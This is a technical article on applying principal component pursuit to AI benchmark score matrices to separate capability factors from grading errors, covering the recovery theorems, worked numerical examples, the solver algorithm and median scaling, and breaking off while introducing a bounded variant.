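# Separating capability structure from grading error in AI benchmark scores with principal component pursuit

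## Score matrices, capability factors and heavy-tailed errors

Principal component pursuit splits a table of numbers into a part that a few underlying quantities can generate and a part made of errors, which may be large but should be few. Candès, Li and colleagues (2009), in *Robust Principal Component Analysis?*, proved that under stated conditions the split is almost certain to be exactly right, and they tried it on surveillance video and photographs of faces. Tables of AI benchmark scores also seem suited to the method. A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks with a rule for grading the answers, and developers publish their models' scores on dozens of them. The scores rise and fall together, which suggests that a few abilities lie behind them, and some are wrong by tens of points because of grading errors. As of December 2026 no published study seems to have run the method on such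 a table, so the evidence for or against using it has to come from the theorems, the score tables and audits of grading.

### One capability factor

A score matrix has one row per model, one column per benchmark and one score per cell. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) compiled a public matrix of 84 models and 133 benchmarks, and found scores for 23.3% of its cells. The matrix below is a small, invented example with every cell filled.

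| | Mathematics | Coding | Science | Agent tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 90 | 75 | 60 | 30 |
| Model B | 72 | 60 | 48 | 24 |
| Model C | 54 | 45 | 36 | 18 |
| Model D | 45 | 37.5 | 30 | 15 |

A single capability factor generates this table. A capability factor is an unobserved quantity that varies between models and affects scores on several benchmarks. The four models have abilities of 1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. Each benchmark has a loading, which measures how strongly its scores respond to the factor. The loadings are 90, 75, 60 and 30. Each score is the benchmark's loading times the model's ability, so Model B gets 75 × 0.8 = 60 on coding, and every row is a multiple of every other row.

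The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of such ability-times-loading patterns that add up to it. The invented table has rank 1. A second factor, such as a strength in coding that some models have and others lack, would add a second pattern and make the rank 2. A low-rank matrix is highly redundant. Seven free numbers determine all 16 cells of a four-by-four matrix of rank 1, and 430 would determine all 11,172 cells of an 84-by-133 matrix of rank 2. This redundancy may make it possible to spot a wrong cell from the scores alone, because the rest of its row and column imply what its value should be.

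The singular value decomposition recovers the patterns from the scores without knowing the abilities or loadings. It writes any matrix as a sum

σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

in which each u is a list with one number per model and each v a list with one number per benchmark. Every list has length 1 (its squares sum to 1), the u's are at right angles to one another, and so are the v's. The singular value σ gives the size of the pattern, and the rank is the number of singular values above zero. In the invented table u₁ is the list of abilities divided by 1.5, v₁ is the list of loadings divided by 135, σ₁ is 1.5 × 135 = 202.5, and the other singular values are zero. Real scores never give exact zeros. "Low-rank" then means that the first few singular values are much larger than the rest.

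Principal component analysis (PCA) is the same decomposition applied after subtracting each column's mean. The components then describe how the models differ, and the general difficulty of each benchmark drops out. Keeping the first k components gives the rank-k matrix closest to the data in squared error. Real score matrices do look close to low-rank under PCA. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) ran ten models on 23 cybersecurity tasks, and the first component explained 95.25% of the variance.

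Psychologists have long modeled people's test scores as loadings times factor scores, plus error. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) reviews the use of this equation on language models and argues that the dominant factor is largely a proxy for model size. "Capability factor" is therefore best read as a name for a pattern in the scores, and what that pattern measures is a separate question.

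### Sampling error and the error component

Recorded scores depart from the low-rank pattern for two quite different reasons. The model that keeps them apart is

Y = L + S + N

where Y is the recorded score matrix. L is the low-rank component, the part that a few capability factors can generate. S is the error component, meant to hold grading errors: near zero in most cells and large in some. N is ordinary sampling error, which affects every cell because a benchmark has only so many questions.

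The size of N can be calculated from p, the probability that a model answers a question correctly, and n, the number of independent questions in the benchmark. The model's score has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)/n). Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting this figure, estimated from the observed score, beside every right-or-wrong benchmark result. With p = 0.5 and n = 100, it is √(0.25/100) = 0.05, or 5 points. For a score of 65.5% on 5,000 questions, it is 0.7 points.

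Grouped questions carry less information than the same number of independent ones. On DROP, a reading benchmark with many questions per passage, Miller's standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 after a correction for grouping. The 5-point standard error is exact for 100 independent questions, but the usual 95% interval of about ±10 points relies on a normal approximation, which *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) rejects for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

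The entries of N are also not quite independent. Miller splits the variance into a part from the choice of questions in the benchmark and a part from the randomness in a model's answers to them. If difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, the choice of questions accounts for a third of the variance. All models in a column face the same questions, so that third tends to shift their scores in the same direction. The rest is independent, with a standard deviation of about 4.1 points in the 100-question case.

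A developer who trains a model hard on one kind of task may produce a real, isolated strength that looks just like a generous grading error in the matrix. No choice of method removes this ambiguity from S. Rank can be used to find a cell that is out of line with its neighbours, but someone still has to look at the answers to find out why.

### Where large errors come from

Some benchmark answer keys are wrong. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land (2026) describes how benchmark makers freeze their keys at release and later benchmarks copy them, including the mistakes. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) audited 168 benchmarks and found critical faults, including wrong answer keys, in over 25.7% of tasks.

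The model Y = L + S + N can miss errors caused by wrong answer keys, as the invented table shows. If one mathematics key in ten is wrong, and no model gives the wrong answer in the key, every score in the column falls by a tenth, so 90 becomes 81 and 72 becomes 64.8. The column is still a multiple of the abilities, so the whole error is in L, where no method that relies on rank can find it. Wrong keys contribute to S only to the extent that they affect models unequally, as they would if some models had trained on the test and learned its mistakes. Land finds models whose agreement with faulty keys suggests this.

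Answer-extraction code, which turns a model's free text into a choice the grader can mark, behaves more like S in the theory. Hasan and Lwowski (2026), in *Same Outputs, Different Scores*, give the example of a model that is asked to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether an industrial part is defective, and replies that the object is a nail. The benchmark's code picks the option with the most similar spelling, which is "Yes", and marks the reply correct. Changing only the rule for unreadable replies moved accuracy by up to 22 points on identical outputs, but made no difference for models that reply with a clean letter.

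When a question has no fixed answer key, another language model often judges the answer. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, point out that changing the judge can change the score even when the answers stay the same. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five judge models re-judge 4,000 comparisons that humans had already voted on. The rank correlation between each judge's ordering of nine systems and the human ordering ranged from 0.17 to 0.89, where 1 means the orderings are identical.

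Human raters are an imperfect standard too. Han and Kim had only one user's vote per comparison, so they could not distinguish bias shared by the judges from noise in the votes. In *MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark of how well models assess their own limits, all five human raters agreed on 85.5% of 600 items.

Differences in settings between reports disturb the same cells as grading errors, though they are not strictly grading errors because the grading may be faultless. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* warns that differences in set-up and model access make any two scores on one benchmark hard to compare. According to *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, OpenAI reported results on a 477-task subset of the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified, while Anthropic ran the full set for Claude 4 and later changed the number of trials and the use of reasoning. On another benchmark, Terminal-Bench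 2.0, Anthropic found that as many as 6% of tasks failed because of infrastructure crashes mostly unrelated to the model's ability. The Decoder reports that one model's score on the science benchmark GPQA-Diamond ranged from 74% to 80%, depending on configuration.

However, Epoch AI compared developers' own GPQA scores with its standardised runs and found close agreement for most developers. So the typical discrepancy may well be small, even where the worst ones are enormous.

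### What "heavy-tailed" means for a bounded score

Statisticians call that combination a heavy tail. Errors are usually assumed to follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. If they are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 5 points, half of them are smaller than 3.4 points, and an error above 30 points occurs in about two of every billion cells. The Cauchy distribution also has a single hump in the middle, but its tails thin out far more slowly. If its width is chosen so that half the errors are again smaller than 3.4 points, about 7% of cells have an error above 30. The Cauchy has a well-defined median but no mean or variance, and the average of a thousand Cauchy errors is as scattered as a single one.

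The error in a score between 0 and 100 cannot exceed 100 points, so its mean, variance and all higher moments exist, and it cannot literally follow a Cauchy distribution. For score matrices, "heavy-tailed" therefore has to mean something looser, that rare errors are much larger than typical ones. In Berriche and colleagues' comparison of answer extractors, for example, the gap between extractors had a median of 1.3 points over the affected models and a maximum of 79.7. If the gaps followed a Gaussian with that median size, the largest would lie about 41 standard deviations out. Zeng and Papailiopoulos use "heavy-tailed" in the same loose sense for the errors of their score predictions, and report medians for that reason.

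Heavy-tailed errors matter because PCA minimises squared error. Candès and colleagues warn that one grossly wrong cell can make PCA's estimate arbitrarily inaccurate. Bounded scores limit this damage but don't prevent it. For example, extraction code might fail on Model B's coding answers and record 20 instead of 60. To keep the arithmetic short, we take the four loadings as known and estimate only Model B's ability.

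| | Mathematics | Coding | Science | Agent tasks | Sum of squared errors | Sum of absolute errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded score | 72 | 20 | 48 | 24 | | |
| Best squared-error fit (ability 0.635) | 57.2 | 47.7 | 38.1 | 19.1 | 1,106 | 57 |
| Best absolute-error fit (ability 0.8) | 72 | 60 | 48 | 24 | 1,600 | 40 |

Under squared error, a single miss of 40 points counts as 1,600, and the fit can reduce that total by spreading the miss across other scores. This lowers the estimated ability from 0.8 to 0.635. Three correct scores then appear too high, by 14.8, 9.9 and 4.9 points, and the wrong score appears only 27.7 points too low. Under absolute error, the total is 40 if the miss stays in one cell and 57 if it is spread this way, so the best fit leaves the whole error in the wrong score's cell.

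The method in Bai and Feng (2019), *Robust Principal Component Analysis with Non-Sparse Errors*, relies on the same intuition, and its theory allows Cauchy errors if, among other conditions, their median is zero. The invented table suggests why the median matters. If the code had also failed on mathematics and both scores were too low, the wrong cells would carry 165 of the 255 points of loading, and the absolute-error estimate would fall too. If one score were too high and the other too low, that estimate would have stayed at 0.8.

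### Four answers

Candès and colleagues, and Bai and Feng, use convex separation, which applies absolute error to the whole matrix and estimates L and S together in one optimisation. Ordinary low-rank fitting uses squared error, which leaves some contamination in the estimates. Zeng and Papailiopoulos used it to predict hidden scores and were off by a median of 4.6 points. Logistic measurement models work on individual questions and estimate the probability that each AI model answers correctly. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) does this for 5,055 models and 858 questions. The last approach is to correct the grading itself. Hasan and Lwowski want benchmarks to publish both the share of unreadable replies and the scores under at least two grading rules.

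The choice between them depends on three things. The first is whether errors affect cells independently or whole columns at once, and whether they raise scores as often as they lower them. The second is whether incoherence holds, meaning that the factors are spread evenly enough over models and benchmarks that none could be mistaken for a few wrong cells. The third is whether score matrices are large and complete enough for theorems about large matrices to apply. A leading public example has 84 rows, and more than three-quarters of its cells are empty.

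## Separating low-rank structure from sparse errors by convex optimisation

With the loadings known, minimising absolute error confined a 40-point extraction failure to the cell where it happened. In a real score matrix, nobody knows the loadings, the abilities, the number of capability factors or which cells are wrong. Principal component pursuit (PCP) estimates all of these in one optimisation. If the factors are spread evenly enough over models and benchmarks, and the wrong cells are few and scattered, its answer is almost certain to be exactly right, however large the errors are.

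### The program

PCP solves this problem:

minimise ‖L‖∗ + λ‖S‖₁ subject to L + S = Y

Y is the recorded score matrix. ‖L‖∗ is the nuclear norm of the low-rank component, the sum of its singular values. ‖S‖₁ is the entrywise l1 norm of the error component, the sum of the absolute values of its cells. The positive number λ sets the weight of the error term relative to the structure term. The constraint does not allow for sampling error, but *Stable Principal Component Pursuit* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2010) extends the method to small noise in every cell.

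Minimising the rank of L plus some multiple of the number of non-zero cells in S is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. Chandrasekaran, Sanghavi and colleagues (2009) point this out in *Rank-Sparsity Incoherence for Matrix Decomposition*, which proposed the same program as PCP at about the same time. The program replaces both counts with sums. The nuclear norm adds up the singular values of L instead of counting the non-zero ones, and the l1 norm adds up the sizes of the errors in S instead of counting them.

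These sums are convex, meaning that the sum halfway between any two splits is never more than the average of the sums at those splits. A split that no small change can improve therefore has the lowest possible sum. These sums also favour exact zeros. The slope of |x| is the same at 0.1 as at 100, so shrinking a small value to zero lowers the sum as much per unit as shrinking a large one. The slope of x² gets smaller near zero, which is why least squares leaves small errors everywhere.

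Candès and colleagues set λ to 1/√n for an n-by-n matrix, and to one over the square root of the larger dimension for a rectangular one. The square case shows why this is sensible. An error of size e in a single cell has a penalty of e in L and e/√n in S, so the penalty is smaller in S by a factor of √n. A flat pattern with the value a in every cell has a penalty of na in L and n√n·a in S, so the penalty is smaller in L by the same factor. If every cell in one column is off by a, the penalty is √n·a either way, which suggests that errors affecting a whole benchmark will be hard to separate from the low-rank structure.

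### A 9-by-9 example

Suppose nine models take nine benchmarks and every correct score is 60. A scoring bug changes the first model's score on the first benchmark to 0. The true L has 60 in every cell, and the true S has −60 in that cell and zeros elsewhere.

The least-squares rank-one fit keeps only the largest singular value of the recorded matrix, which is 60(4 + √24), or about 533.9.

| | Wrong cell | Other 16 cells in its row and column | Remaining 64 cells |
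| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct score | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Recorded score | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Least-squares fit | 49.0 | 54.5 | 60.6 |

The fit corrects most of the error in the wrong cell, but in doing so it lowers 16 correct scores. The first model's average rises only from 53.3 in the recorded data to 53.9 in the fit, so the correction would barely help anyone ranking the models by their fitted averages.

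For PCP, λ is 1/√9 = 1/3. The table below gives the cost of four ways to split the recorded matrix.

| Split | ‖L‖∗ | ‖S‖₁ | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The truth | 540 | 60 | 560 |
| Everything in L | 587.9 | 0 | 587.9 |
| Least-squares fit in L, the rest in S | 533.9 | 176.7 | 592.8 |
| Everything in S | 0 | 4,800 | 1,600 |

The true decomposition has the lowest objective value of the four. The least-squares fit has a slightly smaller nuclear norm, but it spreads small errors over all 81 cells, and each one adds to the l1 norm.

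### Proving that the true split is optimal

There are infinitely many other splits, so a table cannot settle the matter. A single well-chosen matrix Q can. Write ⟨Q, L⟩ for the result of multiplying matching cells of Q and L and adding up the products. If the largest singular value of Q is at most 1, then ⟨Q, L⟩ ≤ ‖L‖∗ for every L. If no cell of Q is larger than λ in absolute value, then ⟨Q, S⟩ ≤ λ‖S‖₁ for every S. Together these give

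‖L‖∗ + λ‖S‖₁ ≥ ⟨Q, L⟩ + ⟨Q, S⟩ = ⟨Q, Y⟩

for every possible split of Y. The right-hand side is a fixed number, so no split can cost less than it. Any split that costs exactly that much is optimal.

Candès and colleagues look for a Q of the form UVᵀ + W. The columns of U and V are the left and right singular vectors of the true L, and W is the dual certificate. They prove that the true split is the only optimum if W meets four conditions:

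- W is at right angles to the factors, meaning that UᵀW = 0 and WV = 0.
- The largest singular value of W is below 1.
- In each wrong cell, UVᵀ + W equals λ times the sign of the error.
- In each correct cell, UVᵀ + W is smaller than λ in absolute value.

They also need the wrong cells to be distinguishable from a change in the factors, which comes up again below.

In the example, U and V are both single columns with 1/3 in every entry, so every cell of UVᵀ is 1/9. A certificate that works is

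W = −½wwᵀ, with w = (8, −1, −1, −1, −1, −1, −1, −1, −1)/√72.

The vector w marks the position of the wrong cell. It comes from taking (1, 0, …, 0), subtracting the mean of 1/9 from each entry and rescaling the result to length 1. Its entries sum to zero, so W is at right angles to U and V. Because w has length 1, the only non-zero singular value of W is ½. The cells of UVᵀ + W are then:

| Cells | UVᵀ | W | Sum | Requirement |
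| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong cell | 1/9 | −½ × 64/72 = −4/9 | −1/3 | exactly −1/3 |
| Rest of its row and column | 1/9 | ½ × 8/72 = 1/18 | 1/6 | between −1/3 and 1/3 |
| Remaining cells | 1/9 | −½ × 1/72 = −1/144 | about 0.10 | between −1/3 and 1/3 |

All four conditions hold. As a check, the 81 cells of Q add up to 9, so ⟨Q, Y⟩ is 60 × 9 for the all-60 part plus (−60) × (−1/3) for the error. The total is 540 + 20 = 560, which equals the objective value of the true decomposition.

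The remaining requirement is that no non-zero matrix is both confined to the wrong cells and of the form Uxᵀ + yVᵀ, a change to L that keeps its row pattern or its column pattern. In the example, every matrix of that form is a number for each row plus a number for each column. For any two rows and two columns of such a matrix, the top-left cell minus the top-right, minus the bottom-left, plus the bottom-right is zero. A matrix with exactly one non-zero cell breaks this rule, so the requirement is met and the optimum is unique.

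The certificate depends on the position and sign of the error but not its size, so the same W would work if the bug had taken off one point or a thousand. For an error in the other direction, we only need to change W to ¼wwᵀ. Suppose someone types 6,000 instead of 60. The best rank-one fit by least squares would fit the typing error closely and put the 64 cells outside its row and column at about 0.7. PCP would still return 60 in every cell of L, with 5,940 in one cell of S. Chandrasekaran and colleagues attribute this to the two norms, whose optimality conditions involve the positions and signs of the errors and the directions of the singular vectors, but no magnitudes. This is the strongest reason to choose PCP when grading errors are heavy-tailed, because if it is exact for a 5-point error, it is also exact for an 80-point one.

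### Incoherence

No method can separate every matrix into low-rank structure and sparse errors, because some matrices are both low-rank and sparse. *Compressive Principal Component Pursuit* (Wright, Ganesh and colleagues, 2012) gives the simplest example, a matrix with a single non-zero cell. Its rank is 1, so it could be all structure, but it is also sparse enough to be all error. In a score matrix, that cell could reflect a capability that only one model has and only one benchmark measures, or it could be a grading error.

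Incoherence rules out such cases by requiring the factors to spread over many rows and columns. Let L have n₁ rows, n₂ columns and rank r, let Uᵢ be the i-th row of U (the entries for model i in the r left singular vectors), and let Vⱼ be the same for benchmark j. L is incoherent with parameter μ if

1. ‖Uᵢ‖² ≤ μr/n₁ for every model i,
2. ‖Vⱼ‖² ≤ μr/n₂ for every benchmark j,
3. |(UVᵀ)ᵢⱼ| ≤ √(μr/(n₁n₂)) for every cell.

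The squared entries of U add up to r, so the average of ‖Uᵢ‖² over the models is r/n₁. The first inequality therefore limits each model to at most μ times the average share of the factors, and the second does the same for benchmarks. μ can be 1 if the shares are all equal, but it must be at least n₁/r if one model has a factor to itself.

The 9-by-9 example has μ = 1. *Low-Rank Payoffs and Limit Uniqueness in Global Games* (2026), a study in game theory, applies the theorem of Candès and colleagues to a matrix that is perfectly even on one side only. The matrix has one column per market, and all the entries of its right singular vector are equal, so μ is 1 for the columns. For the rows, μ depends on the payoffs. The invented table of four models and four benchmarks in the previous section is uneven on both sides. Model A's entry in u₁ is 1/1.5, whose square is 0.44, while the average squared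 entry is 0.25. That gives μ = 1.78 for the models, and the mathematics benchmark gives the same value for the columns. The third inequality requires a μ of at least 1.78² = 3.16, which is therefore the value for the whole table.

The third inequality is the hardest to interpret. According to Chen (2013), in *Incoherence-Optimal Matrix Completion*, it requires the left and right singular vectors to be "unaligned" with each other, and it has no natural meaning in most applications. Chen proves that matrix completion, which fills in missing cells, does not require it. But if a standard conjecture is true, fast algorithms do require it to split a matrix into structure and error. The conjecture is that no fast algorithm can find a small, fully connected group hidden in a large random network, and Chen shows that a fast splitting method could find one if it worked without the third inequality.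 The restriction would therefore apply to every fast method, not only PCP. It is also mild when there are few factors. If the first two inequalities hold with the value μ₀, the third holds with a value of at most μ₀²r, which is 2 for two perfectly even factors.

Whether the factors behind real benchmark scores are this even is an empirical matter for a later section.

### The recovery theorem

Errors can also be arranged so that they look like structure. Candès and colleagues point out that if the errors in one column exactly cancel its true scores, no method can recover the column. They avoid this in their theorem by assuming that the wrong cells are in random positions. For a matrix with larger dimension n₍₁₎ and smaller dimension n₍₂₎, the full theorem is as follows.

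Suppose that L satisfies the three inequalities with parameter μ, and that the m wrong cells are equally likely to be any set of m cells. Then PCP with λ = 1/√n₍₁₎ returns exactly the true L and the true S, with probability at least 1 − c·n₍₁₎⁻¹⁰, provided that

rank(L) ≤ ρᵣ · n₍₂₎ / (μ (log n₍₁₎)²) and m ≤ ρₛ · n₁n₂.

Here c, ρᵣ and ρₛ are positive constants that do not depend on the matrix. The permitted rank grows almost in proportion to the smaller dimension, and the permitted number of errors is a fixed share of all cells. The user does not need to know the rank or the number and positions of the errors, and has no parameter to tune.

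The proof constructs a certificate like the one in the 9-by-9 example, and it uses every assumption to do so. The cells of UVᵀ must be well below λ so that W can keep the sum within bounds in the correct cells. The third inequality and the limit on rank together guarantee this. W must also produce λ times the right sign in every wrong cell while its largest singular value stays below 1. If a share ρ of the cells are wrong, in random places and with random signs, the largest singular value of the matrix of signs is at most about 4√(nρ). Multiplying by λ = 1/√n leaves 4√ρ, which is small when errors are rare. If instead the errors fill one column and all have the same sign, the matrix of signs has a singular value of √n, and multiplying by λ gives 1, which already reaches the limit on W.

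Candès and colleagues first prove the theorem for errors with random signs, then extend it to any fixed pattern of signs, including errors that all lower scores. The extension at most halves the share of wrong cells that the proof allows. It matters for grading because failed answer extraction often lowers scores. Candès and colleagues also show that if PCP splits a matrix exactly, it still does so after someone corrects some of the wrong cells.

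The theorem's weakness is that it leaves its constants unspecified. One step of the proof requires 4√ρ to be below 1/4, so fewer than 0.4% of cells can be wrong. Simulations suggest that this limit is far too pessimistic. Candès and colleagues generated random matrices of 500 by 500 and larger, mostly with a rank of 5% of the dimension, and corrupted 5% or 10% of the cells. PCP found the correct rank and the correct number of errors every time, with a relative error in L of a few parts per million at most. They also tested 400-by-400 matrices in which each error had the same sign as the true value in its cell. PCP succeeded over a range that looked, if anything, wider than with random signs, although they had expected this case to be harder.

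### How many errors, and where

Ganesh, Wright and colleagues (2010), in *Dense Error Correction for Low-Rank Matrices via Principal Component Pursuit*, assume that the signs of the errors are random as well as their positions. PCP can then recover L exactly with any share of wrong cells below 100%, if the matrix is large enough and λ is adjusted to the share. In their simulations with rank-one matrices of 1,600 by 1,600, the value of λ from their proof worked with 35% of cells wrong, and a value five times larger worked with 75%. The signs need to be random because errors that mostly had the same sign would look like a pattern once they filled most of the matrix.

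The assumption that errors fall in random positions is harder to defend for benchmark scores, because a faulty grader tends to affect many models on the same benchmark. In *Robust Matrix Decomposition with Outliers*, Hsu, Kakade and Zhang (2010) replace this assumption with a limit on the number of wrong cells in each row and column. For perfectly even factors and a suitable λ, their conditions allow about one wrong cell in 15r in any row or column, where r is the rank. That is one in 15 with a single factor and one in 30 with two. They say that dropping randomness reduces the number of errors allowed by roughly a factor of the rank.

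Guarantees of this kind are sufficient conditions, and PCP often works well outside them. In the 9-by-9 example, a single error is one cell in a column of nine, which exceeds the limit of one in 15 in the theorem of Hsu and colleagues, yet PCP corrects it perfectly. If the bug sets two of the nine scores in the first column to 0, a certificate still exists and PCP recovers the truth. If it sets four of them to 0, the true split has an objective value of 540 + 4 × 60/3 = 620, while a split that puts all nine scores in that column at about 19 has a value of only 606. PCP therefore no longer returns the truth, although five of the nine scores are correct and the column's median is still 60.

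Critics of PCP concentrate on these assumptions. In *Transformed ℓ1 Regularizations for Robust Principal Component Analysis*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) say that assuming incoherence and uniformly scattered errors may be "too restrictive to be realistic". They give the example of surveillance video, where people and vehicles occupy connected patches of each frame. Candès and colleagues had conceded the same point about their own video experiments. Their theorem did not apply to their 200 frames from an airport, yet PCP separated the walking passengers from the static background. That is encouraging, but they judged the result by eye, with no correct answer to compare it with. A real score matrix would also lack a correct answer.

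Zhao and colleagues also cite reports that the nuclear norm overestimates the rank. Their alternative replaces both norms with nonconvex penalties that are closer to true counts, and it was more accurate than the convex method in their experiments. However, its algorithm has no proof of convergence and starts from the convex solution. Gong, Lai and Ma (2026), in *Certifying optimality in nonconvex robust PCA*, study another nonconvex method, which fixes the rank in advance and minimises the absolute errors directly. In their simulated test on matrices of 10,000 by 8,000, it was the most accurate of five methods. PCP was the second most accurate, with a relative error of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, and the slowest, at 479 seconds. Their theorem for the nonconvex method permits a rank of order √n, a tighter limit than PCP's, and shows only that the true solution is a local optimum. The global optimum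 may fit some of the errors.

PCP is slower, but the difference hardly matters on a score matrix with about a hundred rows. In return, PCP has a single global optimum that does not depend on a starting point or a guess at the number of capability factors.

### The algorithm

General-purpose convex solvers can handle PCP only up to about 100 rows and columns, because the cost of each step grows with the sixth power of the dimension. Lin, Chen and Ma (2010), in *The Augmented Lagrange Multiplier Method for Exact Recovery of Corrupted Low-Rank Matrices*, give a simpler method that needs one singular value decomposition per pass. It works on the augmented Lagrangian

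‖L‖∗ + λ‖S‖₁ + ⟨Z, Y − L − S⟩ + (β/2)‖Y − L − S‖²,

where the last term contains the sum of the squared cells of Y − L − S. The matrix Z is a multiplier that builds up pressure wherever L and S fail to add up to Y, and β is a positive penalty weight. A simple version starts with S and Z at zero and repeats three steps:

1. **Singular-value thresholding.** Take the singular value decomposition of Y − S + Z/β. Reduce every singular value by 1/β, replace any negative results with zero, and multiply the pieces back together. This is the new L.
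2. **Cell thresholding.** Compute Y − L + Z/β with the new L. Move every cell towards zero by λ/β, stopping at zero. This is the new S.
3. **Multiplier update.** Add β(Y − L − S) to Z.

The first step finds the best L for the current S, and the second finds the best S for the new L. Both steps have exact solutions, so neither needs an inner search. The first step sets small singular values to zero, which lowers the rank, and the second sets small cells to zero, which leaves few errors. The loop stops when Y − L − S is negligible compared with Y. The thresholds in Lin and colleagues are the ones to use in code, because the 2009 preprint of Candès and colleagues misprints them as β and λβ.

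In the 9-by-9 example, the rule that Candès and colleagues use for the penalty weight gives β = 81/(4 × 4,800). The threshold is then 237 for singular values and 79 for cells. The first few passes go like this:

| Pass | L in the wrong cell | L in the rest of its row and column | L elsewhere | S in the wrong cell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 27.2 | 30.3 | 33.7 | 0 |
| 2 | 49.0 | 54.5 | 60.6 | 0 |
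| 3 | 49.0 | 54.5 | 60.6 | −46.2 |
| 4 | 59.4 | 59.9 | 60.5 | −59.4 |
| 7 | 60.4 | 60.2 | 60.0 | −60.4 |

The second pass reaches the least-squares fit. By then the accumulated misfit in the wrong cell is −76, just short of the threshold of 79. On the third pass it reaches −125, and the excess over the threshold moves into S. The fourth decomposition therefore works on a much cleaner matrix, and L moves almost all the way to the true values. No other cell crosses the threshold.

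By the seventh pass, the entries of Z are −0.333 in the wrong cell, 0.167 in the rest of that row and column, and 0.104 elsewhere. These are the entries of UVᵀ + W from the proof above. Z is worth keeping because anyone can use it to check that the algorithm's answer is optimal, by computing Z's largest singular value and largest absolute entry. Whether the optimal answer recovers the true low-rank matrix and errors still depends on incoherence and on the positions of the errors.

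Lin and colleagues speed up the method by increasing β as it runs. They prove that the method converges if β never decreases and the sum of 1/β over all passes is infinite. A constant β meets both conditions. They also prove that the method may stop at a wrong answer if β grows so fast that the sum is finite. On 2009 hardware, Candès and colleagues needed 16 decompositions and 2.9 seconds for a 500-by-500 simulated matrix, but 806 passes and about 43 minutes for the airport video. They suggest that real data may take longer because it departs slightly from the ideal model.

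### Centring and scaling by medians

Unlike pixels, benchmarks have different scales. One may report percentages between 85 and 95, another percentages between 5 and 70, and a third a rating of around 1,500. PCP applies the same penalty λ to a unit of error in every column, so a column with large numbers would dominate both norms. Subtracting a typical score from each column and dividing by a typical spread makes the columns comparable. As in PCA, centring also removes each benchmark's general difficulty.

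Centring and scaling a benchmark's scores by their mean and standard deviation lets grading errors distort the correct scores before principal component pursuit (PCP) can remove the errors. The median, or middle score, and the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance from that score, are less sensitive to such errors. Suppose nine models score 40, 45, 50, 55, 60, 65, 70, 75 and 80 on a benchmark, and a grading failure turns the 80 into 0. The mean falls from 60 to about 51, and the population standard deviation rises from about 13 to 21. The median falls from 60 to 55, and the MAD stays at 10.

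| | Correct scores | After the failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 60 | 51.1 |
| Standard deviation | 13.7 | 22.3 |
| Median | 60 | 55 |
| MAD | 10 | 10 |

The inflated standard deviation does the most harm. It shrinks the differences between the eight correct scores by 39%, so this benchmark would count for less than it should in estimating the factors. It also makes the wrong score harder to detect, because a score only 2.3 standard deviations below the mean would not look unusual. Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation for normally distributed data, and on that scale the wrong score is 3.7 units below the median.

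The shift in the mean causes a subtler problem, because subtracting 51.1 instead of 60 leaves every correct score in the column 8.9 points too high. Across the matrix, such shifts form a rank-one pattern that is the same for all models and non-zero only in the few columns with bad cells, which violates the incoherence condition. Using medians reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Here the median moves by 5 points, though it would not have moved if the failure had hit the lowest score instead of the highest.

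Median centring has the small drawback that it can raise the rank of a matrix by one, whereas subtracting column means never raises it. This cannot happen with a single capability factor and positive loadings, because each column's median is then the median ability times that column's loading, so the centred matrix still has rank 1.

The MAD also fails if more than half of the scores in a column are identical, because it is then zero. This happens in every column of the 9-by-9 example, and could happen on an easy benchmark if many scores tie near 100%. A sensible remedy is a minimum spread, such as the earlier sampling error √(p(1−p)/n), with p kept slightly away from 0 and 1. After PCP has run, multiplying each column of S by the spread used for that column converts the estimated errors back to points.

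## Recovery when every score carries a heavy-tailed error

The recovery theorem for PCP assumes that most recorded scores are exactly right. But even with perfect grading, sampling error makes almost every score slightly wrong, so the errors are not sparse. For example, a model with a 50% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly scores exactly 50 only about 8% of the time, and a model with a 50.3% chance cannot score 50.3.

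Extensions of the theorem do not solve this problem. Ganesh and colleagues allow any share of wrong cells below 100%, but Bai and Feng point out that an error with a continuous distribution is never exactly zero, which makes the share 100%. Stable PCP, by Zhou and colleagues, allows noise in every cell, but its bound on the error in L is the size of the noise times the larger dimension of the matrix. On a 100-point scale, 5 points of noise in each cell of a 100-by-100 matrix would permit a typical error of about 500 points.

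The usual λ, which is 1/√n for an n-by-n score matrix, is also too large for dense errors. Suppose there are no capability factors and every cell holds an error that is equally likely to be positive or negative. The right answer is then L = 0, but PCP returns it only if λ times the largest singular value of the matrix of error signs is at most 1. That singular value is about 2√n, so λ must be below about 1/(2√n). The usual λ is twice that, so PCP would find capability factors in scores that contain only error.

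### Bounded principal component pursuit

Bai and Feng prove that a variant of PCP can estimate L even when every cell is wrong and most of the errors are large. Their method, bounded principal component pursuit (BPCP), solves

minimise ‖L‖∗ + λ‖Y − L‖₁ subject to |Lᵢⱼ| ≤ α in every cell.

In their notation, which the rest of this section follows, N and T are the numbers of rows and columns. Z = Y − L is the whole error matrix, with sampling errors and grading errors added together. The theorem establishes consistency, meaning that the mean squared error of the estimated L goes to zero as the matrix grows. It assumes nothing about the tails of Z, so the errors can follow a Cauchy distribution. It does make these assumptions:

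1. The errors are independent of L.
2. The errors are independent of one another, though their distributions can differ from cell to cell.
3. Every error has a median of zero.
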